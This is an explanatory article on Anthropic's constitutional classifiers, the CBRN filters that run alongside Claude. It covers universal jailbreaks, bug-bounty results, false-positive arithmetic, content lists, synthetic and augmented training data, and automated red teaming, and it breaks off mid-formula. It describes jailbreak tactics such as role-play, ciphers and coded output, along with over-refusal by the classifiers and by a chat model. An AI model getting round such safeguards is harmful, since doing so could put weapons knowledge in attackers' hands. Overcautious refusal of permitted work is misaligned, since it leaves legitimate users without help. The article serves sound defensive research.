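# Permitted-content rules in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

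## What the classifiers do and what counts as a false refusal

Constitutional classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic runs alongside Claude, its family of large language models. They classify text as harmful or harmless. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's messages, another checked Claude's replies, and either could block the exchange. The classifiers screen only for serious help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic relies on Claude's own training to handle other kinds of misuse.

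Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic retrained for this task on artificial examples. Another language model wrote the examples from two lists, one of content to block and one of content to let through. The second list is there because any such filter will also block some harmless requests.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with such weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets around that training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the filters, gives very long prompts and odd capitalisation as examples. A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority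 of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. Someone who has one can effectively use the model as if it had no safeguards.

The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks because its main concern is a non-expert whom the model could raise to the level of an expert. A non-expert cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so the answers have to be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the model has to help with nearly every one. The help also has to be specific, because general textbook knowledge does not get a novice through a technical procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions.

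The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a weblog note also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed that Anthropic counted only a universal jailbreak as a success, because he thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is stronger for a trained chemist stuck at one step, who may need only one answer, than for a novice who needs fifty and would gain little from five. Finding no universal jailbreak therefore does not mean that no harmful information got out, and Sharma and colleagues report that their testers did extract some.

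The definition also varies slightly between documents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) refers to a majority of the target queries, while the earlier paper refers to the vast majority. In Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which offered outsiders money to attack an early version, the test is whether one attack gets answers to "a defined number of specific harmful questions".

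### Why refusal training was not enough

Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without classifiers, the model's own training stopped 14% of them and 86% succeeded. With classifiers, 4.4% succeeded. The prompts were stronger than an average attacker's, because Anthropic included many of the most effective known attacks and Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that failed even against a model with no refusal training. The 86% therefore means that refusal training failed to stop most of the effective attacks.

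A second comparison used a sample of prompts from human testers. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trains to be helpful but never to refuse. Refusal training lowered the success rate to about 14%, an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% starting rate is low, probably because the testers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters, so even the helpful-only model gave no harmful answer.

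In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained Claude to refuse attacks that had previously succeeded, but the training did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A separate filter is also more practical because Anthropic can retrain it when a new kind of attack appears, without changing Claude's training. The filters supplement refusal training. The researchers compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes and an attack gets through only where the holes line up.

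### One request through the 2025 system

Suppose a student asks Claude how a car battery stores energy. Before Claude writes anything, the input classifier reads the whole input, including any standing instructions from the service's operator. A fixed template around the text states the task, and the classifier scores how likely the input is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold Anthropic chose in advance, the system blocks the request. The battery question scores low, so it passes to Claude, the guarded model.

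Claude produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the student sees each token as it appears. The output classifier runs on the answer as Claude produces it and has no access to the question. After each token, it uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer, and the user is left with only the beginning. The estimate stays low throughout the answer to the battery question.

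An attacker may reword a question about a toxin to look like ordinary chemistry, and the input classifier may pass it. If Claude then sets out the dangerous steps in plain language, the output classifier can catch them. To hide the steps from the output classifier, the attacker may then tell Claude to answer in code. Anthropic therefore also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

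When the system stops an answer midway, the harmful part may already be on the screen. Sharma and colleagues checked for this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When the output classifier did the blocking, the researchers cut the answer where it had been stopped and had a language model compare the text up to that point with an unrestricted model's answer to the same question. It rated 117 of the cut answers as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. That share is small, but it depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as harmful.

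During streaming, the system can stop an answer at any token and cannot undo the stop. A harmless answer is therefore cut off if its score reaches the threshold even once in a long explanation.

### Counting right and wrong blocks

Take 1,000 imaginary conversations, 20 of them harmful. The numbers are made up for the sake of the arithmetic.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 20 |
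| Harmless | 49 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a harmful conversation that the classifier blocks. A false positive, also called a false refusal, is a harmless conversation that it blocks. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier blocks, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%.

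Both rates sound respectable, and yet 49 of the 68 blocked conversations, some 72%, were innocent. The reason is that 5% of a large group can easily outnumber 95% of a small one. Write *p* for the share of conversations that are harmful. The filter then blocks more innocent conversations than guilty ones whenever

false-positive rate > true-positive rate × *p* / (1 − *p*).

In the table, wrong blocks outnumber correct ones once the false-positive rate passes about 1.9%. That threshold drops quickly as harmful conversations become rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful conversations has to wrongly block fewer than about one harmless conversation in 10,000 to make more correct blocks than wrong ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, the filter would make 95 correct blocks and about 1,000 wrong ones in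 a million conversations.

Such a filter can still be worth using. A student who gets a refusal loses some time and patience, while a correct block might, in the worst case, prevent a mass poisoning, so it may well be reasonable to accept ten or a hundred wrong blocks for each right one. Given this arithmetic, though, the catch rate alone is not enough to judge the filter.

The false-positive rate is hard to measure directly on live traffic because nobody knows for certain which conversations are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead report the flag rate, the proportion of queries refused, which counts both correct and mistaken blocks. In the table it is 6.8%. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, presents this measurement as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is the false-positive rate. The flag rate and the false-positive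 rate are close only if correct blocks are a small share of all blocks. Sharma and colleagues measured the increase in refusals over Claude without classifiers (0.38 percentage points), because Claude refuses some harmless requests on its own and those refusals should not be attributed to the classifiers.

The two lists define what counts as harmless for the classifiers, and their definitions do not always match common sense. The chemical-weapons classifiers in the 2025 paper had the narrow task of spotting chemical-weapons information, so the list of permitted content includes phishing scams and ransomware. Blocking a request for ransomware is therefore a false positive, although few people would object to it. Conversely, under the template around the input classifier's text, every attempt to teach the model a cipher should be blocked, whatever the cipher conceals. Someone who invents a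 secret alphabet for a children's treasure hunt may get a refusal that follows the classifier's instructions but is wrong by any ordinary standard. A false-positive rate does not include such refusals, because it measures only departures from the rules.

### The three requirements

Sharma and colleagues set three requirements for a defence. It must resist universal jailbreaks. It must be practical to deploy, which means that it adds only a reasonable amount of computation and delay, lets answers start promptly and appear as the model writes them, and produces false positives rarely enough not to frustrate legitimate users. It must also be flexible, so that developers can extend it to new kinds of harm and adapt it to new methods of attack.

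A filter can stop every jailbreak by blocking everything, but it would then refuse harmless requests too. Anthropic's designers put robustness first in their prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Nearly all of those refusals were presumably false, since few users are likely to be seeking weapons. The written lists make the classifiers flexible. To cover a new danger, the developers change the categories, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without having to gather and label examples by hand.

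### Two uses of the word "constitution"

Anthropic had earlier used the word "constitution" in a different sense. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), it meant a set of roughly ten plain-language principles used to train the assistant itself. A model answered a harmful prompt, criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its preferences supplied the reward for further training.

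The constitution behind the classifiers lists kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. In Anthropic's example, it allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. A later example is closer to the cases that cause trouble. Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. A filter has to tell the two apart even though they share much of their vocabulary. Anthropic describes both this constitution and the one used to train Claude as principles "to which the model should adhere". This is imprecise, because the content lists train the filters and don't change Claude.

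A third document adds to the confusion. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, except where errors are so costly that predictability becomes critical, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A filter against help with chemical weapons seems to meet both conditions.

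### From prototype to redesign

Anthropic announced on 8 August 2024 that it would pay invited outsiders to attack an unreleased safeguard system, as Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That system was the prototype of the constitutional classifiers, and nobody found a universal jailbreak over two months of attempts. The paper followed in January 2025, with results for a revised version that refused far less often.

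From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break a version of the classifiers that guarded against chemical-weapons questions, and one entry succeeded with a universal jailbreak. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes another invitation-only programme, which Anthropic opened that May to test an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to the new Claude Opus 4. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the redesign, in which a check that uses little compute screens all traffic by monitoring Claude's internal activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that reads the question and answer together.

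## Writing the forbidden and permitted categories

Sharma and colleagues published both lists for their chemical-weapons classifiers, a harmful constitution of content to block and a harmless constitution of content to allow. The lists are made up of short phrases and together fill two pages.

### The harmful constitution

The harmful constitution covers any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating, or weaponizing and delivering a Schedule 1 chemical. Another heading, evasion of controls, also covers Schedule 2 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls less strictly. Two items under that heading concern data on how to access chemical laboratories and on when and where chemical research is taking place.

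The writers used the Convention's schedules, so they didn't have to define a dangerous chemical themselves. Anyone can look up whether a substance is on Schedule 1, whereas people could disagree about whether bleach is dangerous. However, the list is very broad because it covers "any conversation" about its topics, whatever the purpose or level of detail. Read literally, it forbids a historian's account of how a state manufactured nerve agents, because that is a conversation about production. It also forbids a pharmacist's question about how to prepare chlormethine as a gel, because that is a question about formulation. Chlormethine is a nitrogen mustard that doctors use against some cancers, but it is also a Schedule 1 chemical.

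### Three groups of permitted content

The harmless constitution is much longer, with well over a hundred entries in three groups.

About forty entries concern harmless chemistry, including common medicines, cleaning products, cooking, cosmetics, batteries, water purification and high-school laboratory procedures. Examples written from these entries train the classifier not to block text for chemical vocabulary alone.

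Another thirty or so concern harmful content outside chemistry, such as fake IDs, counterfeit money, phishing, ransomware, insider trading and planning a school shooting.

The remaining fifty or so are harmless and unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice, persuasive essays, workout plans and making a sandwich. They add everyday topics to the training data, alongside a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text.

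Some entries outside chemistry look odd until one sets them beside the harmful constitution, whose vocabulary they share.

| Forbidden heading or item | Permitted entry with similar wording |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Ordering a product on Amazon |
| Production | Scaling up production of agriculture |
| Formulation | Increasing concentration when working |
| Weaponization and delivery | Developing release systems for a computer program |
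| Evasion of controls | Circumventing export controls for animals |
| Access to chemical laboratories | Accessing a college laboratory |
| Chemical research in progress | Describing ongoing research on cancer treatments |

A classifier that relied only on the phrase "release system" would misclassify the programmer's question. The pairs appear to be meant to prevent such shortcuts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies the same idea systematically. It describes a publicly downloadable filter for user prompts, modelled on Anthropic's method. For each harmful subcategory, the filter's constitution lists the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a filter is most likely to mistake for harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire-science teaching.

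These pairs are harder to tell apart than most of Anthropic's. The arsonist and the investigator discuss the same subject for different purposes, whereas a software release and a weapon's release share only the word "release". Anthropic's pairs therefore do less to prepare a classifier for legitimate chemists whose subject is close to the forbidden one.

### Why hacking is on the harmless list

"Harmless" here means only that the content is not about chemical weapons. Claude's training and Anthropic's other safeguards have to deal with other harmful content, such as the planned bank robbery that Sharma and colleagues give as an example.

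A filter built around Schedule 1 chemicals might stop some requests for ransomware if it also blocked hacking. But it could also block legitimate students and professionals, because it has no rule for telling them from criminals. Its developers would also find its errors harder to interpret. If it blocked a question about passwords, they could not tell whether it had misclassified the question as chemistry or was blocking hacking questions without a written rule to do so.

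Classifiers can learn a wider rule from their training examples than their instructions state, which *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) calls "overflowing". Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models on artificial conversations about cyber harm, with an instruction to look only for that harm. The trained models also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation.

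Their criteria for allowed content, which covered education, defence, authorised security work and similar legitimate purposes, may explain why. If every allowed example was innocent, a model could sort the training data correctly by blocking anything harmful, so training would not push it towards the narrower rule. Anthropic's harmless constitution supplies examples that are plainly harmful but still labelled as allowed. Martin and Roger instead trained the model further on general instructions, which largely removed the overflow but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

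The choice of starting model can cause a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers when they started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had no assistant training. They suggest that training an assistant to be harmless gives it a general idea of harm that conflicts with the list. For instance, it may treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution forbids it only in connection with chemical weapons.

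That distinction explains why the harmful non-chemistry group includes "Creating a bomb", its most surprising entry. Making a bomb would ordinarily count as chemistry, so the group's name makes sense only if "chemistry" is shorthand for the subject of the chemical-weapons rule.

### Entries close to the line

One permitted entry allows very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. Without it, a pupil who asked what sarin is might get a refusal, although any encyclopedia has the answer. But "very basic" and "vague" are matters of degree, and the constitution does not define their limits. A historian's account of a nerve-agent programme is neither basic nor vague, but it is far from a recipe. The writers could have permitted history, law and civil defence by name. When Sharma and colleagues added machine-written attacks to a training set, they balanced them with harmless questions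 on the same subjects, such as how civilians can protect themselves and whether international law bans chemical weapons.

They left both the attacks and the harmless questions out of the training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the harmless questions were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. They advise keeping such questions away from the boundary between forbidden and permitted content. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, by contrast, 48% of the records are harmless prompts written to lie close to a particular harm. The two approaches are easier to reconcile if the problem is labelling. Examples near the boundary help only if they are labelled correctly, since wrong labels do damage, and a vague rule makes wrong labels more likely.

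The entry on the chemistry of fireworks and their colours is an easier case. Fireworks sound dangerous because they involve burning and toxic metal salts, but they have nothing to do with Schedule 1. The entry corrects for a likely classifier error and requires no real judgement about risk. It mentions explaining fireworks but not making them. Since even bomb-making is outside this filter's task, the filter should also allow a hobbyist's request for help building a rocket, and Claude can then decide whether to help.

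Requests about college laboratories are harder to classify. The harmless list includes "Accessing a college laboratory", but the harmful list includes data on how to access chemical laboratories, and many college laboratories are chemical laboratories. If a first-year student asks how to get a key card for the teaching laboratory, both entries fit the request, and the lists contain no rule about which takes precedence.

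The forbidden item comes directly beneath evasion of controls, so the writers may have meant only access that helps someone get around those controls. Under that reading, the key card is permitted. If the item is read on its own, it also forbids a campus map.

Someone writing these lists would have to spell out which information is permitted. They could separate teaching laboratories from those that hold controlled substances, or ordinary entry from getting past a lock. They could also forbid access information only where the conversation involves a scheduled chemical. Each of these rules depends on information the classifier may not have. For example, the output classifier reads only Claude's answer, and a list of opening hours looks the same whoever asked for it.

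Sharma and colleagues treat overlaps more carefully in another version of the rules in the same paper, which they used to grade attackers' results. They gave a language model a similar pair of lists and asked it to pick out the dangerous details in an answer. In those lists, laboratory safety and introductory chemistry are harmless only "when not related to a Schedule 1 chemical", so the harmful list takes precedence. The published harmless constitution permits laboratory safety protocols without that condition, so, read alone, it would also permit the protocols for handling a nerve agent.

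### How fine the categories should be

Anthropic uses a few broad headings for forbidden content and many short entries for permitted content. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its subject far more finely, into 46 constitution files with 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine of the files describe harms, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, along with the harmless content closest to each harm. The other 17 cover subjects such as programming, health and daily life.

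The report argues for fine categories mainly because the model that writes the examples tends to repeat a few typical cases when given a broad instruction, and narrower instructions force it to produce a wider range of cases. Fine categories also make it possible to write close harmless counterparts. For example, it is easier to name a harmless counterpart to setting a fire than to "violence". When the filter fails, its developers can also see which subcategory the failure came from.

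The report also lists three drawbacks of finer categories: some subcategories end up with too few examples, the line between permitted and forbidden content may fall in different places in neighbouring subcategories, and labels become less reliable. The filter scored well against other open filters, but those also differ from it in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of finer categories.

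The right degree of detail also depends on the harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* deliberately gives chemical and biological weapons a narrow band of nearby harmless content, while drugs and fraud get a broad one. This approach fits Anthropic's classifiers, whose forbidden categories can stay coarse because few people have a legitimate need to discuss producing nerve agents. Most of the writing effort belongs in the permitted categories, which cover the chemistry that many people legitimately need to discuss.

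### Topics on neither list

The constitution has no general rule for subjects it doesn't list. The classifier scores an unlisted topic based on the training examples that topic most resembles. The input classifier's template includes instructions to treat a conversation as not harmful if nothing about it is obviously strange or suspicious, and to flag unintelligible text.

University chemistry is probably the most important gap. The laboratory entries on the harmless list stop at high-school level, and the harmful list begins with scheduled chemicals. Most of what chemistry students and working chemists do falls between the two, and entries such as polymers, metallurgy or chromatography cover only some of it. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. Sharma and colleagues attributed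 this to the classifiers' limited grasp of technical material and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The gap in the list may also have contributed. If so, adding categories for advanced chemistry could help without a larger model.

### Adding what an earlier classifier refused

Sharma and colleagues describe a loop in which they train a classifier, find the harmless categories it blocks too often, add those categories to the harmless constitution and train again. If a classifier kept blocking questions about pesticides, for example, the developers could add "explaining how common garden pesticides work", and the next training set would contain many such questions labelled as harmless.

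In preliminary experiments the loop reduced false refusals, and the researchers expected further categories to reduce them again. The harmless constitution had already grown considerably after the prototype. But the researchers also changed the thresholds and the training data, among other things, so it is unclear how much of the fall in refusals since then came from the longer list. Removing entries is a more direct test, and the classifiers did worse when any of the three groups was missing.

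The loop can correct only mistakes that somebody notices. If few people ask about a category, the classifier will refuse few requests in it, and perhaps nobody will complain. Each new permitted category also gives attackers another subject they can use to disguise harmful requests, so developers have to check after every round that the classifier still catches them. A pesticide category would need particular care, because some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents.

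### What a reader can learn from the lists

Sharma and colleagues claim that written lists are flexible and also let anyone who reads the categories see how the classifiers are supposed to behave. The claim is reasonable. A chemist with no training in machine learning could read these two pages and object to an entry, while an ordinary set of labelled examples may contain thousands of separate judgements with no stated reasons. The researchers also report that they adapted their classifiers quickly during development.

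Editing the lists works better for covering new subjects than for catching new ways of hiding a request, though. Anthropic said in its announcement that it can rapidly adapt the constitution to new attacks, but a new way of hiding a request about nerve agents adds no new category of content. The public challenge of February 2025 did not test the speed of updates, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

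The lists also don't fully describe what the classifiers are meant to do. For instance, the rule against ciphers is in the template but on neither list. The chemical-weapons lists don't describe the later systems either, for which Cunningham and colleagues used a constitution covering all CBRN weapons.

Even a complete list would record only what its writers intended. The classifier learns from the examples and may learn something else. Martin and Roger's models, for example, were instructed to look for cyber harm but flagged misinformation. The instruction gave no sign of this, and the researchers found it by using the models to score conversations from outside the category. A year after the first paper, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it as future work to generate targeted examples that teach classifiers "the intended decision boundary".

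## Turning the categories into training data

The classifier learns from thousands of complete questions and answers, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless", so a phrase such as "Explaining high-school chemistry" is not enough to train it. Sharma and colleagues outline how they turned the two lists into labeled examples, but withhold some details for security reasons.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of the training set, made for a filter against biological weapons. It held about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Models from the Claude 3.5 series wrote all of them.

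### Writing the questions and answers

A helpful-only model writes the examples, because ordinary Claude would refuse to write the dangerous half. It starts with questions for the categories on both lists. For school chemistry, it might write "Why does vinegar fizz on baking soda?" or "Why did my litmus paper turn red in lemon juice?" (The school-chemistry examples here and below are invented.)

The model then writes answers. For the vinegar question, it explains how the acid reacts with the baking soda and releases carbon dioxide, which forms the bubbles. The question and answer both come from a permitted category, so both get the label "harmless" without anyone labeling them by hand. The model also writes harmful answers for the data set, because the output classifier has to tell the two kinds apart.

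Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model, working from written instructions, looks for accidental refusals and removes them. If the answer to the vinegar question were "Sorry, I can't discuss chemical reactions", the classifier would learn nothing about school chemistry from it. Refusals do more damage among the forbidden examples, where "Sorry, I can't help with that" would be labeled "harmful" and the output classifier could learn to block Claude's refusals.

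A model can also write something that doesn't fit the category it was given, which makes the label wrong. Martin and Roger built a similar pipeline, used Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution for one of their data sets, and added a check on the labels. A model invented ten users and 200 situations, half of them to block and half to allow. It then wrote up to 15 conversations for every combination of user, situation and label, producing 53,333 of a possible 60,000.

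Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the user had a legitimate purpose, and Martin and Roger compared the grades with the intended labels. Filtering removed about one in eight conversations, leaving 46,623. The grader may have been wrong about some of those removed, but the removal rate still suggests that the category alone is an unreliable label for a noticeable share of machine-written text.

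### Rewriting each example

*HaloGuard 1.0* points out that prompts a model writes freely tend to be clean and uniform in style. Real users misspell words, write in many languages and paste in long instructions, and attackers disguise what they want. Data augmentation rewrites the examples in other forms while keeping their meaning.

Sharma and colleagues used translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these. The early data set also included ciphers and "pre-fills", where the input contains the start of the assistant's answer. The vinegar question could change in the following ways.

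| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Why does vinegar fizz on baking soda?" | Harmless |
| Translation | The same question in French | Harmless |
| Paraphrase | "What makes the bubbles when vinegar meets baking soda?" | Harmless |
| System prompt | The question, with instructions to act as a tutor for 13-year-olds | Harmless |
| Attack style | The question inside a role-play about a professor who ignores all rules | Harmless |
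| Combination | The role-play in French, with the tutor's instructions | Harmless |
| New cipher | An invented alphabet, followed by the question written in it | Harmful |

Ciphers are an exception to the principle that the label follows the meaning, because the classifiers are meant to block every attempt to teach the model a cipher. In the early data set, the constitution included this rule.

Five languages, four paraphrases, three system prompts and six attack styles would turn one question about vinegar and baking soda into 360 versions. All of them would still cover the same topic, so augmentation varies the form of a question but cannot make up for a missing category.

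### Why harmless examples need disguises too

If developers disguise harmful training examples to imitate attackers, they should disguise harmless ones in the same ways. Suppose a training set has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples, and the developers turn half of the harmful ones into role-play but none of the harmless ones. Every role-play in the data is then harmful, so a classifier can get 5,000 examples right by recognising role-play, whatever the characters are talking about. It may later block a harmless request, such as a teacher asking Claude to play Marie Curie.

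More generally, let *h* be the share of training examples that are harmful. Let *a* be the share of harmful examples that have a certain format, and *b* the share of harmless examples that have it. Among all examples in that format, the harmful share is

*a* × *h* / (*a* × *h* + *b* × (1 − *h*)).

If *b* is zero, the result is 1, and the format alone marks an example as harmful. If *a* and *b* are equal, the result is *h*, the same as in the whole data set, so the format carries no information about the label and the classifier has to rely on the content. Balancing the formats also protects against attackers. If only harmless examples came with a tutor's system prompt, an attacker could make a request look safer by adding one.

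Sharma and colleagues augmented both harmful and harmless examples for the prototype. They do not report an experiment that augmented only the harmful ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Other developers have adopted the same approach. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter trained against a program that keeps generating new disguises for prompts. The program disguises both harmful and harmless prompts so that the filter doesn't learn to associate complicated formats with malice. *HaloGuard 1.0* does the same with language, using its 46 languages for both harmful and harmless examples.

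Some evidence from chat models also suggests that disguise alone can cause refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced a collection that includes prompts written like jailbreaks but without harmful intent. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model refused such prompts in 17.5% of attempts.

The researchers tried each prompt four times, and the model refused about 9% of the prompts every time. If refusals had been spread evenly over the prompts, that figure would have been about 0.1%. The prompts that the model always refused account for roughly half of all refusals. Something in those prompts therefore triggered refusals consistently, and training on disguised harmless examples can correct this kind of error.

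### The benign pool

The training data also include a benign pool, a fixed set of ordinary harmless inputs and outputs. For the main system, Sharma and colleagues obtained it from outside contractors and used no production traffic. For the prototype, they used preference-modelling data sets, which contain prompts with alternative answers. Developers normally use such data sets to teach a model which answers people prefer.

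Generated examples cover only the subjects someone listed. A general pool can include requests that nobody would think to put in a chemical-weapons constitution, such as how to word a condolence card or repair a spreadsheet formula. It probably also includes phrasing unlike that of the model that wrote the generated examples.

The fixed pool of ordinary text may include a few questions about vinegar by chance, but it contains little of the vocabulary that harmless and forbidden chemistry share. It also can't supply more examples of a subject that the classifier wrongly blocks, as a new permitted category can.

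Sharma and colleagues don't say why they avoided production traffic. Privacy is an obvious reason. Live traffic may also contain a few harmful conversations, which would enter the pool labeled as harmless.

However, contractors' questions may not resemble what users send. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens, or very roughly 14,000 words. Training on short questions would poorly prepare a classifier for inputs that long, because a suspicious-looking phrase has many more places to appear in a harmless document of that length. In their 2026 redesign, Cunningham and colleagues still suggested that data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

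### Attacks written by a model

Augmentation applies known attack styles to existing questions. To get longer and more varied attacks, Sharma and colleagues used automated red teaming, in which one language model tries to break another system's safeguards. They prompted a helpful-only model with forbidden questions from the synthetic data and descriptions of known attack techniques.

The model first outlined a whole conversation in stages, each covering one turn or part of a turn, and then wrote the text for each stage. Working in two steps made the attacks long and complex enough to be useful. Successful attacks went into a collection from which the researchers could draw examples for later attempts.

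Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful if helpful-only models classified the target's response as harmful and not a refusal. When they trained classifiers on every successful attack, the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests.

Anthropic's researchers found that successful attacks often didn't get an answer to the original question. A conversation meant to extract a synthesis procedure might end in a general discussion of laboratory ventilation. If that conversation enters the training set labeled as harmful, the classifier learns to treat discussion of ventilation as a sign of danger. These loosely relevant attacks also lowered performance in the automated evaluations, so the extra refusals did not improve protection.

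The researchers therefore added a stricter filter. For each forbidden question, a helpful-only model wrote a reference answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the attack's output with that answer on main ideas, level of detail, accuracy, completeness and relevance. An attack stayed in the data only if its output overlapped enough with the reference answer.

These attacks were all harmful examples, so adding them alone would have skewed the training data towards "harmful", especially for conversations that mention weapons. To balance them, the researchers added nearly as many harmless conversations about dangerous topics, with questions such as "What is sarin gas?" A language model generated topics from lists of harmful and harmless subjects, then wrote conversations of one or several turns. The harmless subjects came directly from the constitution, so school chemistry could appear again,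 perhaps in a long conversation about why acids corrode metals.

Attacks and the harmless examples used to balance them generally made up less than 2% of the training data. In a set of 70,000 examples, that would be fewer than 1,400, about half of them attacks.

### Wrong and contradictory labels

Automated red teaming improved the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left the red-teaming data out of the later chemical-weapons system because the benign questions were too close to the forbidden categories. Sarin, for example, is a Schedule 1 chemical, and a general answer to "What is sarin gas?" may well mention who first made it and how. That answer would be labelled harmless in the data, while a very similar paragraph generated from the "production" category would be labelled harmful.

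Training cannot resolve such a contradiction. Suppose the classifier cannot distinguish between the texts in a group, and a share *q* of them have the label "harmful". If it gives them all the score *s*, its average training loss is

−*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*).

The loss is lowest when *s* equals *q*. If 100 of 400 similar paragraphs are labeled "harmful", the best score for all 400 is 0.25. That is too high for a pupil's general question and too low for a real request for help with production. Adding more examples with the same contradiction doesn't change the score, and moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

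One option is to leave such cases out of the data. Sharma and colleagues did this with the red-teaming examples, and Martin and Roger told the model that generated their situations to avoid grey areas. This makes the labels more reliable, but it gives the classifier little guidance on the borderline questions that are most likely to cause false refusals.

The omission also removed the machine-written attacks, although the stated objection was only to the benign questions. Keeping the attacks without the benign questions would have brought back the imbalance. The training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers still included jailbreak styles, which were added through augmentation.

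Developers could also replace yes-or-no labels with degrees of confidence. While developing their probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, Cunningham and colleagues tried using probabilities from a larger trained classifier as labels, and got results similar to those with the original labels. This is weak evidence that labeling errors were not the main obstacle there, because the larger classifier may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Anthropic's researchers had not given up on automated red teaming, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed as a way to improve future training data.

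### Advice on data quality

Sharma and colleagues consider it crucial to remove refusals and off-topic responses from the synthetic data. They advise other developers to check, before training on machine-written attacks, that the attacks get harmful answers from a helpful-only model, because poor attacks can make a classifier worse. They also recommend making the harmless categories clear and comprehensive, since the quality of the generated examples depends on them.

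The researchers say this advice comes from their experience building the system, and they acknowledge that they did not rigorously validate all of it in controlled experiments. For example, their warning against benign questions near the boundary is based on preliminary experiments for which they give no figures.

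## Training the classifiers and setting the blocking threshold

A harmless conversation can get a refusal because training left its score too high or because the developers set the blocking threshold too low.

### The input classifier

The input classifier is a language model that predicts the next token. Sharma and colleagues put the input in a template that ends with the first words of a reply, "The dialog was". The model can continue with either "harmful" or "not", and the probability it gives to "harmful" can serve as the score. For a question about car batteries, a trained model might give 0.02 to "harmful" and 0.98 to "not".

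The researchers also tried a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state directly into a score. Next-token prediction performed better for both classifiers, by a wider margin for the input classifier. The researchers suggest that next-token prediction resembles the model's original training, so the model can use what it learned about language there. A value head adds new parameters, which may fit the training examples too closely. The template also gives the model useful context by describing the task and the possible answers.

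### The output classifier

Sharma and colleagues still chose a value head for the output classifier, because it made streaming simpler to implement. The classifier needs a new score after every token, and a value head can compute one from the internal state that the classifier already has at that point. Call that state *h*(*t*), a long list of numbers that represents the first *t* tokens of the answer. The value head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get *z*(*t*). It then converts the sum into a probability:

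*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*(*t*))).

For an answer of *T* tokens with the label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

loss = λ × next-token loss + the sum, over *t* from 1 to *T*, of BCE(*y*, *p*(*t*)).

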